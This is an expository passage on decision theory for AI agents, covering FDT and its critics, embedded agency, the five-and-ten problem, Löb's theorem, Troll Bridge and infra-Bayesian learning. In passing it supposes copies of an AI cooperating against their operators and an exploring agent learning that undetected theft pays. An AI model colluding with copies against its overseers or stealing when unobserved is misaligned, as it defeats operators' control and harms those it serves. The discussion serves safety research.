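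The same rule answers an older objection to EDT. Suppose a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the usual reading, an EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, although quitting does nothing for her health. An FDT agent smokes, because a lesion, unlike a predictor, does not respond to anyone's reasoning. But Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon this example, because if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking could not be evidence of the lesion.

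### What FDT leaves open

FDT leaves the problem of counterfactuals unsolved. Its formula requires a diagram showing what depends on the output of the agent's procedure, and Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has one. Pearl worked out how to infer causation from evidence, but nobody has done the same for this wider kind of dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. It is also unclear what it means to suppose that the procedure had a different output. Its output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so this is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. They answer that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may be false, and that people are fairly good at thinking about how others predict them, so workable methods must exist.

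FDT's account of updatelessness is incomplete. An updateless agent judges policies by the beliefs it had before its observations, and Demski asked which beliefs those should be. Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. An agent that has not calculated the digit will think it has a 50% chance of being odd. A faster agent may have known the digit long before it met Omega, and it is unclear whether that agent should choose as if it didn't know. Demski said he had at times thought that updatelessness was doomed, and that researchers would need another reason for paying Omega.

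Coordination is easy with an exact copy and much harder with anyone else. In the same exchange, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked how many votes besides their own a person should expect to influence by deciding to vote in a presidential election. Demski would look at how strongly that person's decision correlates with other people's. But he thought the answer would usually make no difference, since few voters resemble someone who votes because of decision theory.

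Agents who can study each other may also settle on a terrible arrangement. Suppose each player in the dilemma above suspects that the other will cooperate 1% of the time with anyone who follows this rule, and never with anyone else. If both follow it, each can expect about $11,000. A player who doesn't follow it gets at most $1,000. So both may follow it and give up almost all of the $1,000,000 each could have had. A theory of choice should explain how capable agents avoid this without letting others exploit them, but neither FDT nor its updateless relatives had a general answer.

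### Whether the puzzles reward irrationality

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected it, and he published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He wrote that decision theorists already accepted that irrational people sometimes do better, and he took the prisoner's dilemma with a twin and Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes to be examples.

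Schwarz gave a simple case of blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Functional decision theory (FDT) tells you to refuse, because a reliable blackmailer would probably have left you alone if you were the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz called this advice "insane" because you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He also admitted that neither side could prove its view from neutral premises.

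Refusing is a good policy only if the blackmailer almost never threatens people who would refuse. If he demands $1, ruin would cost $1,000,000, and he threatens everyone who would pay, then refusing is the better policy only if he threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Against a less accurate blackmailer, an FDT agent would pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on the claim that FDT agents end up with more. Schwarz replied that this depends on how we compare the agents. If a CDT agent and an FDT agent face identical full boxes, the CDT agent leaves with $1,000 more. The FDT agent does better only if we also count how often each sees a full box.

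Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. A problem in which a predictor pays people for following a particular theory would be unfair. Newcomb's predictor, they argue, responds only to whether people take one box, not to why. Schwarz replies that a defender of CDT can call Newcomb's problem unfair too, because the outcome also depends on the contents of the box, which the agent can't control. Yudkowsky and Soares have no precise definition of fairness. They point out that someone could copy an FDT agent and punish whoever acts as the copy does. The FDT agent would always lose this game, even though the punishment depends only on what people do.

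Jesse Clifton and a co-author, who work on AI safety, have since argued more generally that "winning" cannot settle which decision theory is right. People may feel strongly that an agent wins by refusing to pay in a blackmail case, but that feeling is an intuition about the case, not an objective measure of performance.

Schwarz also suggested changing what agents care about instead of how they choose. A CDT player who cared as much about her twin's winnings as her own would cooperate, because cooperating raises their combined winnings from $1,001,000 to $2,000,000 if the twin cooperates, and from $2,000 to $1,001,000 if the twin defects. A proud person who would rather be ruined than give in has little to fear from a blackmailer who knows this. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thought that situations like it practically never arise. That may be true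 of people, but an AI system could meet its twin or a good predictor much more often, because software is easy to copy and inspect.

### The Bomb case

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) tried to find a case in which almost nobody would accept FDT's advice. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

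Under CDT and EDT, you pay $100 and live. Under FDT, you take Left, because if your decision procedure had that output, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not placed the bomb, and you would have saved $100. FDT therefore violates what MacAskill called Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that someone who is certain what each act will bring should choose the act with the best result. He thought that any plausible theory must satisfy this principle.

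Demski replied in the comments that Left is the best choice given the probabilities in the problem. People who would take Left even after seeing a bomb see one in only 1 of every 10²⁴ cases. If burning to death is as bad as losing *D* dollars, their policy costs *D*/10²⁴ dollars on average, whereas taking Right costs $100. Left is the better policy unless *D* is more than 10²⁶. Demski compared someone who complains about the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor. He thought anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents get into it, and that we should judge a theory by how its followers do across everything that might have happened to them.

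The comparison with a gambler is imperfect because a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, while the person facing the bomb can still pay $100 and live. The two sides disagree about whether the earlier odds still matter once she knows how things turned out. The Bomb case makes this disagreement clear but doesn't settle it.

An agent that judges by the earlier odds can still use evidence. MacAskill objected that this approach would tell someone who once expected to prefer avocado to choose an avocado sandwich, even after they had tasted both and found that they prefer hummus. Demski answered that even before tasting, the best policy is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to like. Judging by the earlier odds gives different advice from ordinary updating only in special cases, such as when what the agent sees depends on a prediction of how it would respond.

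Wei Dai noticed that the story does not specify what the simulated person saw. If the simulation showed an empty Left box, a person who sees a bomb knows that the predictor has made a mistake, and an updateless agent also takes Right. If the simulation showed a bomb, the person can't tell whether she is real or simulated. A selfish person would then choose Right, because nothing matters to her if she is only a simulation. Dai's updateless theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it requires an agent to care about the world as a whole rather than whichever copy it happens to be. He thought this might be a serious problem for a theory of how people should choose, but not for a theory about AI systems, because nobody needs to make them selfish in this way.

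MacAskill and Schwarz also doubted that FDT was defined precisely enough to give advice. Suppose a predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She has no model of the agent's procedure, so an FDT agent would apparently take both boxes, although the case for taking one never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. Or suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Whether it runs the same procedure as ours depends on how we interpret the sign, and MacAskill thought there was no further fact about whether the procedures are the same. Schwarz added that anything follows from a contradiction, so if we suppose that a procedure gives an output it mathematically can't give, we can infer that the box is empty, that it holds a million dollars, or that it contains a round square.

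These objections count against FDT as a finished theory, but they support MIRI's broader argument. If nobody can say what it means for two machines to run the same procedure, or what would follow if a procedure had a different output, some concepts are missing. Demski agreed that the lack of an account was a grave problem, but he did not think CDT or EDT could avoid it in the end.

### Right acts and good ways of choosing

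MacAskill thought that much of the dispute came from conflating two questions. Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act was right, from a decision procedure, which is a method worth using. In chess, checkmating the opponent is the criterion for winning, but a player who thinks only about that will do worse than one who follows rules such as not bringing out the queen too early. MacAskill took CDT and EDT to be criteria for judging acts, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mostly seemed to be asking which procedure gives the best results over an agent's life. A causal decision theorist can therefore hold that defecting is the right act and that it is still better to be the sort of person who cooperates.

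In reply to a similar argument, Bensinger said that MIRI was mainly interested in the criterion. Its researchers wrote out algorithms because this forced them to find out what a rule implied. He also thought it counted heavily against CDT that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself would choose to follow a different rule. The new rule would be odd, because the agent would cooperate with copies made after the rewriting but not with earlier copies, whose actions the rewriting can't affect. Bensinger saw no reason why the rational choice should depend on when a copy was made.

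The critic he was answering thought this a weak objection. Utilitarians may do more good if they don't think like utilitarians, and few philosophers think this refutes utilitarianism. The critic cared more that a theory never recommend an act certain to make things worse, but could defend this preference only as an intuition.

Paul Christiano thought the disagreement over updatelessness was largely about words. In the 80,000 Hours interview quoted in the *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, he said that hopefully nobody thinks people should build an AI that uses causal decision theory. Causal decision theorists would themselves advise against it, because it would have bad consequences. He thought the two sides largely agree about what to build and differ over which questions are interesting and what "right" means. He saw the choice between causal and evidential reasoning differently, and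 thought most people were simply uncertain about it. He also drew a practical rule from updatelessness. Someone deciding whether to reveal a secret should remember that nobody would have told it to them if they were known to reveal secrets.

In 2026 Elias Schmied proposed a way to separate the two questions, called "commitment theory" in the summary of the post series *Decision theory and metaphysics*. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be good to commit in advance to refusing blackmail or to paying Omega. Schmied suggests making a single general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who keeps this commitment will act as FDT recommends, even in the Bomb case, without having to claim that each act is rational in itself. Decision theory can still be used to describe rational acts, and commitment theory to work out what the general commitment covers.

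This makes updatelessness easier to understand but does not clarify counterfactuals, because a person still has to know how a copy or predictor would respond to a commitment to know whether it is good. Wei Dai was reluctant to accept the proposal for another reason. Until researchers had ruled out a better theory, on which it is always right to do what is rational, he did not want to concede that people should make their future selves irrational. Schmied does not regard commitment theory as the whole truth either, and defends the metaphysical claims that the full view requires.

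### What remains if the philosophers are right

If Schwarz and MacAskill are right that a rational agent defects against its twin, takes both boxes and gives Omega nothing, then CDT's advice in these cases is correct, and Bensinger loses much of his evidence that people misunderstand choice. The cases would be like the puzzle about infinity that Soares had at age ten, in which two reasonable ideas about size conflict only for infinite collections. People expect that a rational act will never be certain to make things worse, and that rational agents won't end up predictably poorer than irrational ones. These ideas conflict when someone copies or predicts the agent. Philosophers resolve the conflict by applying the first idea to acts and the second to kinds of agent. On this view people were confused, but this distinction had already cleared up the confusion, and no new theory of rational choice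 was necessary.

Developers would still have to decide what kind of agent to build. MacAskill expected the answer to be far messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, and to depend on facts about the world and on how much computing power the agent has. This makes an elegant general theory less likely, but it is still just as important to know, for example, whether a thousand copies of an AI system would cooperate with one another against their operators.

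Bensinger's critic objected that even a proof that utilitarianism is true would teach us little about how minds or computers make decisions, and that the same might hold for a proof that it is rational to take one box. This is a good objection to treating verdicts about Newcomb's problem as discoveries about optimisation. It has less force against research on counterfactuals, because any program that weighs its options has to represent acts it will not perform. In his comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski pointed out that an agent that is a computer program may be able to prove what it is going to do. If it then considers doing something else, it has to suppose something that contradicts its proof. This difficulty arises even without a twin, a blackmailer or Omega, and it would remain if everyone agreed to take both boxes.

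## What "if I did otherwise" means for an agent inside its world

Soares explained where decision theory enters the problem of AI in a passage that Bensinger quoted in his 2018 comment. Let *f* be a function that takes the AI's next action as its input and returns how good the universe will be if the AI takes that action. The whole AI problem is then to find an input that makes *f* large. No real computer can calculate such a function exactly, so the AI needs a sound way of handling logical uncertainty. Decision theory is needed to specify which function *f* is, because "if the AI takes that action" can mean more than one thing.

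A better search can't determine which function to maximise, because that choice has to be made before the search begins. In Newcomb's problem, the causal reading gives a function whose value is $1,000 higher for taking both boxes than for taking one, while the evidential reading gives one whose value is $979,000 lower. A flawless optimiser will take both boxes if it has the first function and one box if it has the second.

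Even without a predictor, the choice of *f* is difficult for any agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agency*, Garrabrant and Demski compared two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He affects it only by pressing buttons and observes it only through a screen, and he is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head. For him, the game is a function from button presses to pictures. To find out what a different button would do, he puts a different input into the function.

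"Embedded Agency" describes Emmy, a robot who lives in the world she is trying to change. Which action she takes is a fact about that world, and she will only ever take one. The paper contrasts her with Alexei, who acts on his world from outside it: "Alexei can poke the universe and see what happens ..." AIXI is an agent like Alexei.

Garrabrant and Demski called Emmy's situation embedded agency. She has no controller marking the boundary between her and the world. She is smaller than the world, so she can't store a complete model of it. She can think about herself and rebuild herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. Garrabrant and Demski divided the subject into four problems, which are how Emmy can choose, model a world too big for her to store, trust a successor smarter than she is, and stop her parts from pursuing their own goals. Decision theory is the first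 of these, but they regarded all four as aspects of one problem. For example, under updateless decision theory, an agent does what its earlier self would have wanted, but an agent smaller than its world will meet situations that its earlier self could not have imagined.

### A program has only one output

Soares and Fallenstein stated Emmy's difficulty in its simplest form, for a deterministic program in a deterministic world. The program's code and input fix its output, just as the rules of arithmetic fix the sum of two numbers. To compare its options, the program has to predict what would happen if it gave an output that it does not give. A claim about what would happen in that case is a logical counterfactual, because it supposes that a mathematical fact is false. Ordinary counterfactuals are easier to understand, because somebody who took the left road could have taken the right one without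 any change in the laws of logic.

EDT's formula is undefined for an act that the agent knows it won't perform. The formula uses the probability of an outcome given the act, which is the probability that both occur divided by the probability of the act. For such an act, both numbers are zero, so the formula divides zero by zero.

CDT avoids the division by using Pearl's "do" operation, which *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes as replacing the equation for the act with a constant. This works well once someone has written the equations and made the act a single variable. But an accurate description of a robot would include its transistors, none of which is labelled "the action". Soares and Fallenstein imagined an agent that might overheat and has to choose between actions that take different amounts of computation to select. A model that represents the whole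 decision as a single variable leaves out the information about heat.

People rarely notice this step because they do it for the agent when they describe a problem. They specify the boxes or the banknotes but leave the chooser unspecified, so that they can try different ones. Garrabrant and Demski thought that dividing up the world this way was most of the task, and Emmy has to do it from inside that world.

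### The five-and-ten problem

The simplest example of what can go wrong involves no predictor and no copies. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. The agent and its world are both short programs, and each can refer to the other's code. The world pays out whichever bill the agent takes. Before choosing, the agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of this form, where *x* and *y* are amounts of money:

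"If I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*."

If the agent finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though nobody would expect it to find a proof that the smaller bill pays more.

To see why, we need two facts about logic. The first is that "if A, then B" is false in formal logic only when A is true and B is false. When A is false, the whole statement is true, whatever B is. The second is Löb's theorem, which came up earlier as the obstacle to an agent's trust in its successors. Write □P for "P is provable". For any statement P:

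□(□P → P) → □P

If a formal system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true," then it can prove P. A system can therefore prove that its own proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can prove that statement anyway.

Now let P be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0."

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. The agent will eventually find a proof in which the $5 pays more, so it takes the $5.
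3. The world pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10. The second half of P begins with a false supposition, so it is true as well.
5. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent's formal system can verify this by examining the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

The agent rejects the $10 because of a proof that the $10 pays nothing, and the proof is correct only because the agent rejects the $10. Garrabrant and Demski call this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since an agent that ran out of time before finding the proof would have taken the $10 by default. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never finds out what it pays.

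They admit that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent relies on a proof only when it chooses the $5. A fairer agent would accept any proof about what the two bills pay and take the better one. If it looked at short proofs first, it would get this problem right, because it is very easy to prove that the $10 pays $10. But in a world that is harder to predict, the legitimate proof becomes longer while the spurious one barely changes in length, so the fairer agent may find the spurious proof first.

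The wiki entry *5-and-10*, last edited in March 2026, describes a similar mistake in ordinary language. Suppose I decide to take the $5. I always go for the most money, so the $5 must be worth more than the $10. Therefore I should take the $5.

Löb's theorem can also help agents. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. A proof that both cooperate would make both of them cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. This still works when the length of the proof search is limited, if the limit is high enough. Here a self-fulfilling proof, like the one that costs the first agent $5, leads to the best result the two programs can both have.

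### Whether anything is puzzling here

People can think about themselves and still take the $10 without difficulty. In the comments on the 2018 post *Decision Theory*, where Demski and Garrabrant first published this part of their work, one reader asked what in human decision-making was so hard to formalise. Demski answered that a person who knows she will take the $10 may also have absurd ideas about the alternative. If she imagines taking the $5, she might conclude that she would have to be blind. Her idea does no harm because she is taking the right bill, whereas the formal agent is taking the $5 and has an equally absurd idea about the $10.

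Another response is that the puzzle comes from using the wrong "if". A reader commenting on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* blamed it on trying to use the logical "if" as a counterfactual "if". *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* similarly objects to judging an option by what we could infer from having chosen it. This diagnosis is correct, and Garrabrant and Demski would accept it, but it doesn't explain how the counterfactual "if" works when the supposition is logically impossible.

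Defining "if" by logical implication is appealing because it is exact. In *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, DiGiovanni asked for arguments that an agent should think of itself as an algorithm instead of a physical object. One reader replied that this seemed the only way to make decision theory well defined. The reader said an AI that knows its own source code could define the consequences of an act as whatever follows logically from the statement that the code outputs that act, but added that open problems remained. One is the five-and-ten problem, where "I get $0" follows logically from the statement that the agent's code outputs "take the $10".

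A more radical view is that there are no counterfactuals, only possible states of the world. A reader called Shmi argued in the comments on the 2018 post that an agent who acted differently would be a different agent. On this view, an agent facing the two bills should examine its own program, see that the program takes the $10, and stop there. In physical terms, what an observer knows about a situation is compatible with a vast number of exact microscopic states. Some lead to one choice and some to another, and the observer can only work out how probable they are. Asking what would have happened if Oswald had not shot Kennedy means asking about the states that fit what we knew beforehand and in which he doesn't shoot.

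This works fairly well for people, because nobody knows the exact state of anyone's brain. It works badly for a program that knows its own code. Suppose a robot at a fork in the road wants to reach a supermarket on the right, but is almost certain that its program turns left. Reaching the supermarket is worth 10 to the robot, going left is worth 0, and wandering about with a damaged processor is worth −100. In nearly all the states where the robot turns right, a cosmic ray has hit its circuits. Averaging over those states gives turning right a value close to −100, so the robot turns left, as it expected. The average is accurate, but Garrabrant and Demski think the robot has gone wrong if this is why it always goes left. Soares and Fallenstein noticed that a robot like this would even pay to have itself reset if it learned that it had taken the best action.

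Nesov gave Shmi a different reply. Shmi assumed that the agent would examine its program and read off the answer "$10", but the program's output may depend on what it does with the result. If the agent finds "$5", it can still take the $10, in which case the result it found was impossible. To respond well to whatever it might find, an agent must therefore be able to reason inside situations that can't occur. Shmi was not persuaded, and thought a wrong result simply called for a better way of analysing programs.

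Garrabrant and Demski were willing to grant that agents invent their counterfactuals and that none are objectively correct. They thought this left the main question open, because intelligent agents do something when they weigh their options and nobody could write down what it is. They took the five-and-ten problem as a sign of confusion because it arises when the agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum of money. They were not predicting that future machines would stop working when they discovered what they were about to do.

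The example shows that several exact definitions of "if I did otherwise" fail for agents that search for proofs about their own source code, but developers don't build AI systems that work this way.

### Exploration and the chicken rule

Developers who train AI systems by trial and error can find out what untaken actions do by making the system act at random now and then. The robot at the fork would sooner or later turn right and find the supermarket. Garrabrant and Demski took this method seriously but saw drawbacks. Some actions are irreversible, and a system that tries everything will eventually try shutting itself off. The system must also be unable to predict its random actions, or it may treat what it learns from them as irrelevant to its normal behaviour.

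Acting at random can also have different results from doing the same thing on purpose. Garrabrant and Demski imagined an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants somebody who would not steal even if they could get away with it. A single random theft may go unpredicted and unpunished, so the agent learns that stealing is profitable. If it then made stealing its policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

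Logicians have a tidier method called the chicken rule. If the agent proves it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. As long as its logic is consistent, it can never prove in advance that it won't take a particular action.

The chicken rule removes the spurious proof from the five-and-ten problem. The agent knows that its world pays $10 to whoever takes the $10. If it could also prove that taking the $10 pays $0, it could prove that it won't take the $10, since one act can't pay both amounts. The chicken rule would then make it take the $10, contradicting what it had proved. A consistent agent therefore never finds such a proof, and with enough time it proves what each bill pays.

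### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat, another MIRI researcher, found a problem in which the chicken rule itself causes trouble. Demski explained it in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and staying away is worth 0.

In the version that troubles EDT, the agent is certain of everything it can prove. It follows a probabilistic form of the chicken rule:

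- If it gives crossing a probability of zero, it crosses.
- If it gives staying a probability of zero, it stays.
- Otherwise it chooses the act with the higher expected utility, given that it performs that act, and stays if there is a tie.

The troll counts only the first of these as a dumb reason to cross. If the agent's logic is consistent, that case never arises, so the agent could walk across and collect its 10. Instead it can reason as follows:

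1. Suppose I can prove "if I cross, I get −10", and suppose I cross.
2. I would be certain that crossing is worth −10, which is worse than the 0 I get for staying. So I can't have crossed because it looked better.
3. I must have crossed because I gave crossing a probability of zero. That is a dumb reason, so the troll blows up the bridge and I get −10.
4. A proof of "if I cross, I get −10" would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, I can prove it.

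The agent is now certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, so it stays where it is without weighing the risk. A sensible gambler in its place who thought there was one chance in a million that the agent's logic was inconsistent would value crossing at 0.999999 × 10 − 0.000001 × 10 = 9.99998. The agent would still refuse to cross even if an explosion meant losing only a millionth of a unit.

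Demski considered an agent that uses logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Even after crossing safely for a long time and collecting 10 on every trip, the agent might find the proof and never cross again.

Demski called this "the real smoking lesion". EDT agents are said to give up smoking because smoking would be evidence of poor health, and this agent likewise avoids the bridge because it would take crossing as evidence that it is insane. He thought this was a better example than the original, whose set-up had never satisfied him.

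One reader thought the agent was being sensible, because it would cross only if it had proved that crossing is a good idea, which means proving its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the bridge would explode. This argument concerns an earlier version of the problem, in which the agent relies entirely on proofs and the troll attacks if the agent's logic is inconsistent. Demski agreed that such an agent has a good excuse for staying away, because it can't prove that the bridge is safe, but he objected to its certainty that the bridge is unsafe. A chess player considering an unusual move should work out what the move does on the board. She should not reason that only a lunatic would play it, and that the move therefore loses because a lunatic would play the rest of the game badly too. That reasoning is circular, since the move looks insane only because she avoids it,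 and it might make her reject a good move.

Demski did not expect such trolls to matter much in practice. He joked that the relevant danger might involve "alien superintelligences trolling human-made AGI", and he allowed that the problem might be too hard. He used the problem to test theories of counterfactuals. Agents that reason logically are vulnerable to spurious proofs unless they follow the chicken rule, but agents that follow it can still fail at Troll Bridge. A full account of logical counterfactuals might solve both problems.

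### Attempts at an answer

FDT does not contain such an account, because it relies on a notion of logical dependence that nobody has supplied. Soares and Fallenstein tried two approaches in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. The first added logical connections to Pearl's diagrams, but they did not know how to draw the connections or how a change to one part should spread to the others. The second searched for proofs, as the five-and-ten agent does.

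Eisenstat suggested that people were looking for the wrong thing, and that a theory of counterfactuals should perhaps allow agents many different opinions about what would happen if they acted otherwise, and rule out only incoherent ones. The rules of probability work this way. They allow any probability for rain, but require someone who gives rain 30% to give no rain 70%. Under such a theory, an agent can cross the bridge, because it may go on believing that crossing would turn out well even after proving "if I cross, I get −10".

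In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski accepted much of this in 2021 but thought it too permissive. He argued that what an agent thinks would happen if it performed an act should match what it expects given that it does perform the act, which is the quantity EDT uses. Otherwise a bookmaker could offer the agent a set of bets that it would accept but that together guarantee it a loss. Eisenstat came to agree.

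Demski also had a more practical reason to want a tighter constraint. Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's game repeatedly, with $1 in the small box and $10 in the big one if a perfect predictor expects one-boxing. The agent starts out believing in physical causation. It takes only the big box, gets $10, and concludes that it would have got $11 by taking both. Since it did not take both, nothing it observes can refute this. It may believe this forever, although everyone who takes both boxes gets $1.

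But if counterfactual expectations must equal conditional ones, the agent seems to end up refusing to cross the bridge, as it would under EDT. Demski's solution was to keep the two equal in reality without calculating one from the other. An agent might expect 10 from crossing on both measures. In the troll argument's imagined case, where the agent can prove that crossing brings −10, its conditional expectation drops to −10. Its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10, and the agent acts on that one. It would therefore cross because crossing looked good, which is not a dumb reason, so the troll would leave the bridge alone. The third step of the argument fails, so Löb's theorem never applies. The agent has no proof that crossing is bad, and its two expectations remain equal at 10.

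Demski had not constructed an agent that works this way. He needed rules that would make the two expectations agree as the agent learns but still let them differ inside the troll argument. He considered treating an agent's opinions about an act like bets that are called off if the agent doesn't perform the act. In the repeated Newcomb game, the belief that two-boxing would have paid $11 would then gain no support from rounds in which the agent took one box. He had felt for about a year that the problem of counterfactuals was "mostly settled", if the mathematics worked out. Even then, updatelessness and the problems of several agents reasoning about one another would remain.

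Some recent research uses the evidential "if" without trying to pass Troll Bridge. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) learn in a world that contains other agents, and they predict their own actions along with everything else. To estimate an action's consequences, they condition on taking it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most obvious way to put AIXI inside its world: having it predict its own actions as well as its observations. Researchers had usually assumed that this approach would fail, without proving it or analysing it in detail.

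Probability has also helped with the related problem of how an agent can trust its successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from the observation that Löb's theorem does not obstruct agents that reason with probabilities instead of demanding proofs. It sketches conditions under which several kinds of updateless agent would keep their own way of making decisions.

### Kosoy's objection

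Commenting on Finnveden's (2019) post *Formalising decision theory is hard*, Vanessa Kosoy objected that MIRI and academic philosophers both treated learning a model of the world and using it to make decisions as separate problems. Decision theorists start by giving the agent a complete model, such as a causal diagram, and argue about how to use it. She argued that a real agent has to learn everything it knows, and that a type of model means little without a method for learning models of that type.

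In Newcomb's problem, the agent is supposed to know how the predictor behaves, and Kosoy asked how it found out. If it learns by playing the game many times, an ordinary program that learns from rewards will end up taking one box. Such programs look like followers of CDT, but the "causes" they learn about are not physical causes. They take one box because, as far as the program can tell, doing so makes the money appear.

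Her claim depends on whether the predictor foresees the program's occasional random choices as well as its usual policy. If it foresees only the policy, a program that usually takes one box will get $1,001,000 whenever it happens to take both, and will learn that taking both pays more. The hypothetical security guard makes the same mistake about stealing. James Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that this is a general problem when the world responds to a learner's policy. Many standard learning programs can settle only on a policy that looks best to an agent already following it, which may not be the policy that earns the most.

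Kosoy's own solution was to have the agent learn incomplete models, which describe some features of the world and leave others open, and choose the policy with the best guaranteed result. She used XOR blackmail as an example. In one incomplete model, termites come 1% of the time whatever the homeowner does. If this is true and termites cause $1,000,000 of damage, refusing to pay guarantees an average loss of no more than $10,000. In a second model, termites never come when the homeowner pays. This model also fits everything the homeowner has seen, but it guarantees almost nothing, because it leaves open how often the letter will arrive and give her a chance to pay. The agent therefore learns to refuse.

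Counterfactual mugging was harder because no observation can show an agent what Omega would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Kosoy's agent could not learn to pay unless it could commit itself in advance and so see the effects of its commitments. She doubted that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve the problem without such commitments.

Demski strongly agreed that learning and deciding belong together, but he did not think repetition removed the puzzle. Suppose an agent faces the last Newcomb-like problem of its life. It has no future rounds to consider, so it takes both boxes, and a predictor who foresees this leaves the big box empty. An agent that reliably takes one box would do better even in that single round. Kosoy worried that such examples could become absurd. She had once joked about a "predictor" that was one line of code that always defects, with a note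 claiming that it defects only because it knows you will. Demski accepted that some predictors are too weak to deserve any consideration, but neither of them could say exactly which ones.

Kosoy's approach developed into infra-Bayesianism, a theory that also offers an answer to what it means for a program to do something it doesn't do. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* assumes a perfect predictor and treats any act that goes against the prediction as a contradiction. The imagined world stops at that point, and nothing that would have followed is counted. The agent then assumes the worst about what the predictor expects.

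In the same termite example, a homeowner deciding whether to pay considers two cases and assumes the worse one. If the predictor expected her to pay, her average loss from paying is $10,990, as before. If the predictor expected her to refuse, the letter comes only when she has termites, and paying contradicts the prediction. That 1% of cases drops out, and she loses nothing in the other 99%. Paying therefore counts as a $10,990 loss. The same calculation for refusing gives $10,000 in both cases, so she refuses. A contradiction can never make a policy look worse than it is, because the imagined world stops there and no further losses are counted. Under the same method, an agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and pays in counterfactual mugging. If its initial hypotheses include the right one, it can learn these policies over repeated rounds, and a theorem gives conditions under which this works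 for other problems.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. The agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. It also had a better worst case than ordinary learners in a test where the agents had no basis for assigning probabilities. So far it handles only problems that have a few possible outcomes and in which nothing carries over from one round to the next.

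Kosoy's objection therefore changes the case for research on counterfactuals but does not remove it. She thought MIRI had asked the question badly, but her alternative is also a mathematical theory of how an agent should act in a world that contains and responds to it. Her objection does count against studying Newcomb-like problems in isolation from learning.

Kosoy and Demski discussed Troll Bridge again in 2021. The troll argument works only on agents that become certain of whatever they can prove, and infra-Bayesian agents need not do this. Demski thought it quite plausible that agents trained by Kosoy's methods would cross the bridge, because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that kept them from crossing. But he expected a highly capable agent of this kind to use logical reasoning internally, and its designers would still not know how that reasoning avoided the troll argument.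 He thought this was an important question for anyone interested in counterfactuals, but did not claim that alignment was likely to depend on the answer.

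## The separate worry that a flawed decision theory makes an AI exploitable

Some people also valued this research because they feared that an AI with a bad rule for making choices would lose to other agents, through blackmail or one-sided bargains, even if its makers had given it good goals. MIRI's researchers thought that even a very intelligent AI, if it started with CDT, would correct only part of this weakness when it noticed it was losing and changed its rule. Yudkowsky called the result "Son-of-CDT".

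### How a CDT agent would rewrite itself

Soares and Fallenstein made the argument with a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself is about to be copied and will then play against its copy. If it keeps CDT, both will defect and the agent will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate before it is copied, the copy will inherit the new rule and the agent will get 2. CDT recommends the rewriting because it causes the copy to cooperate.

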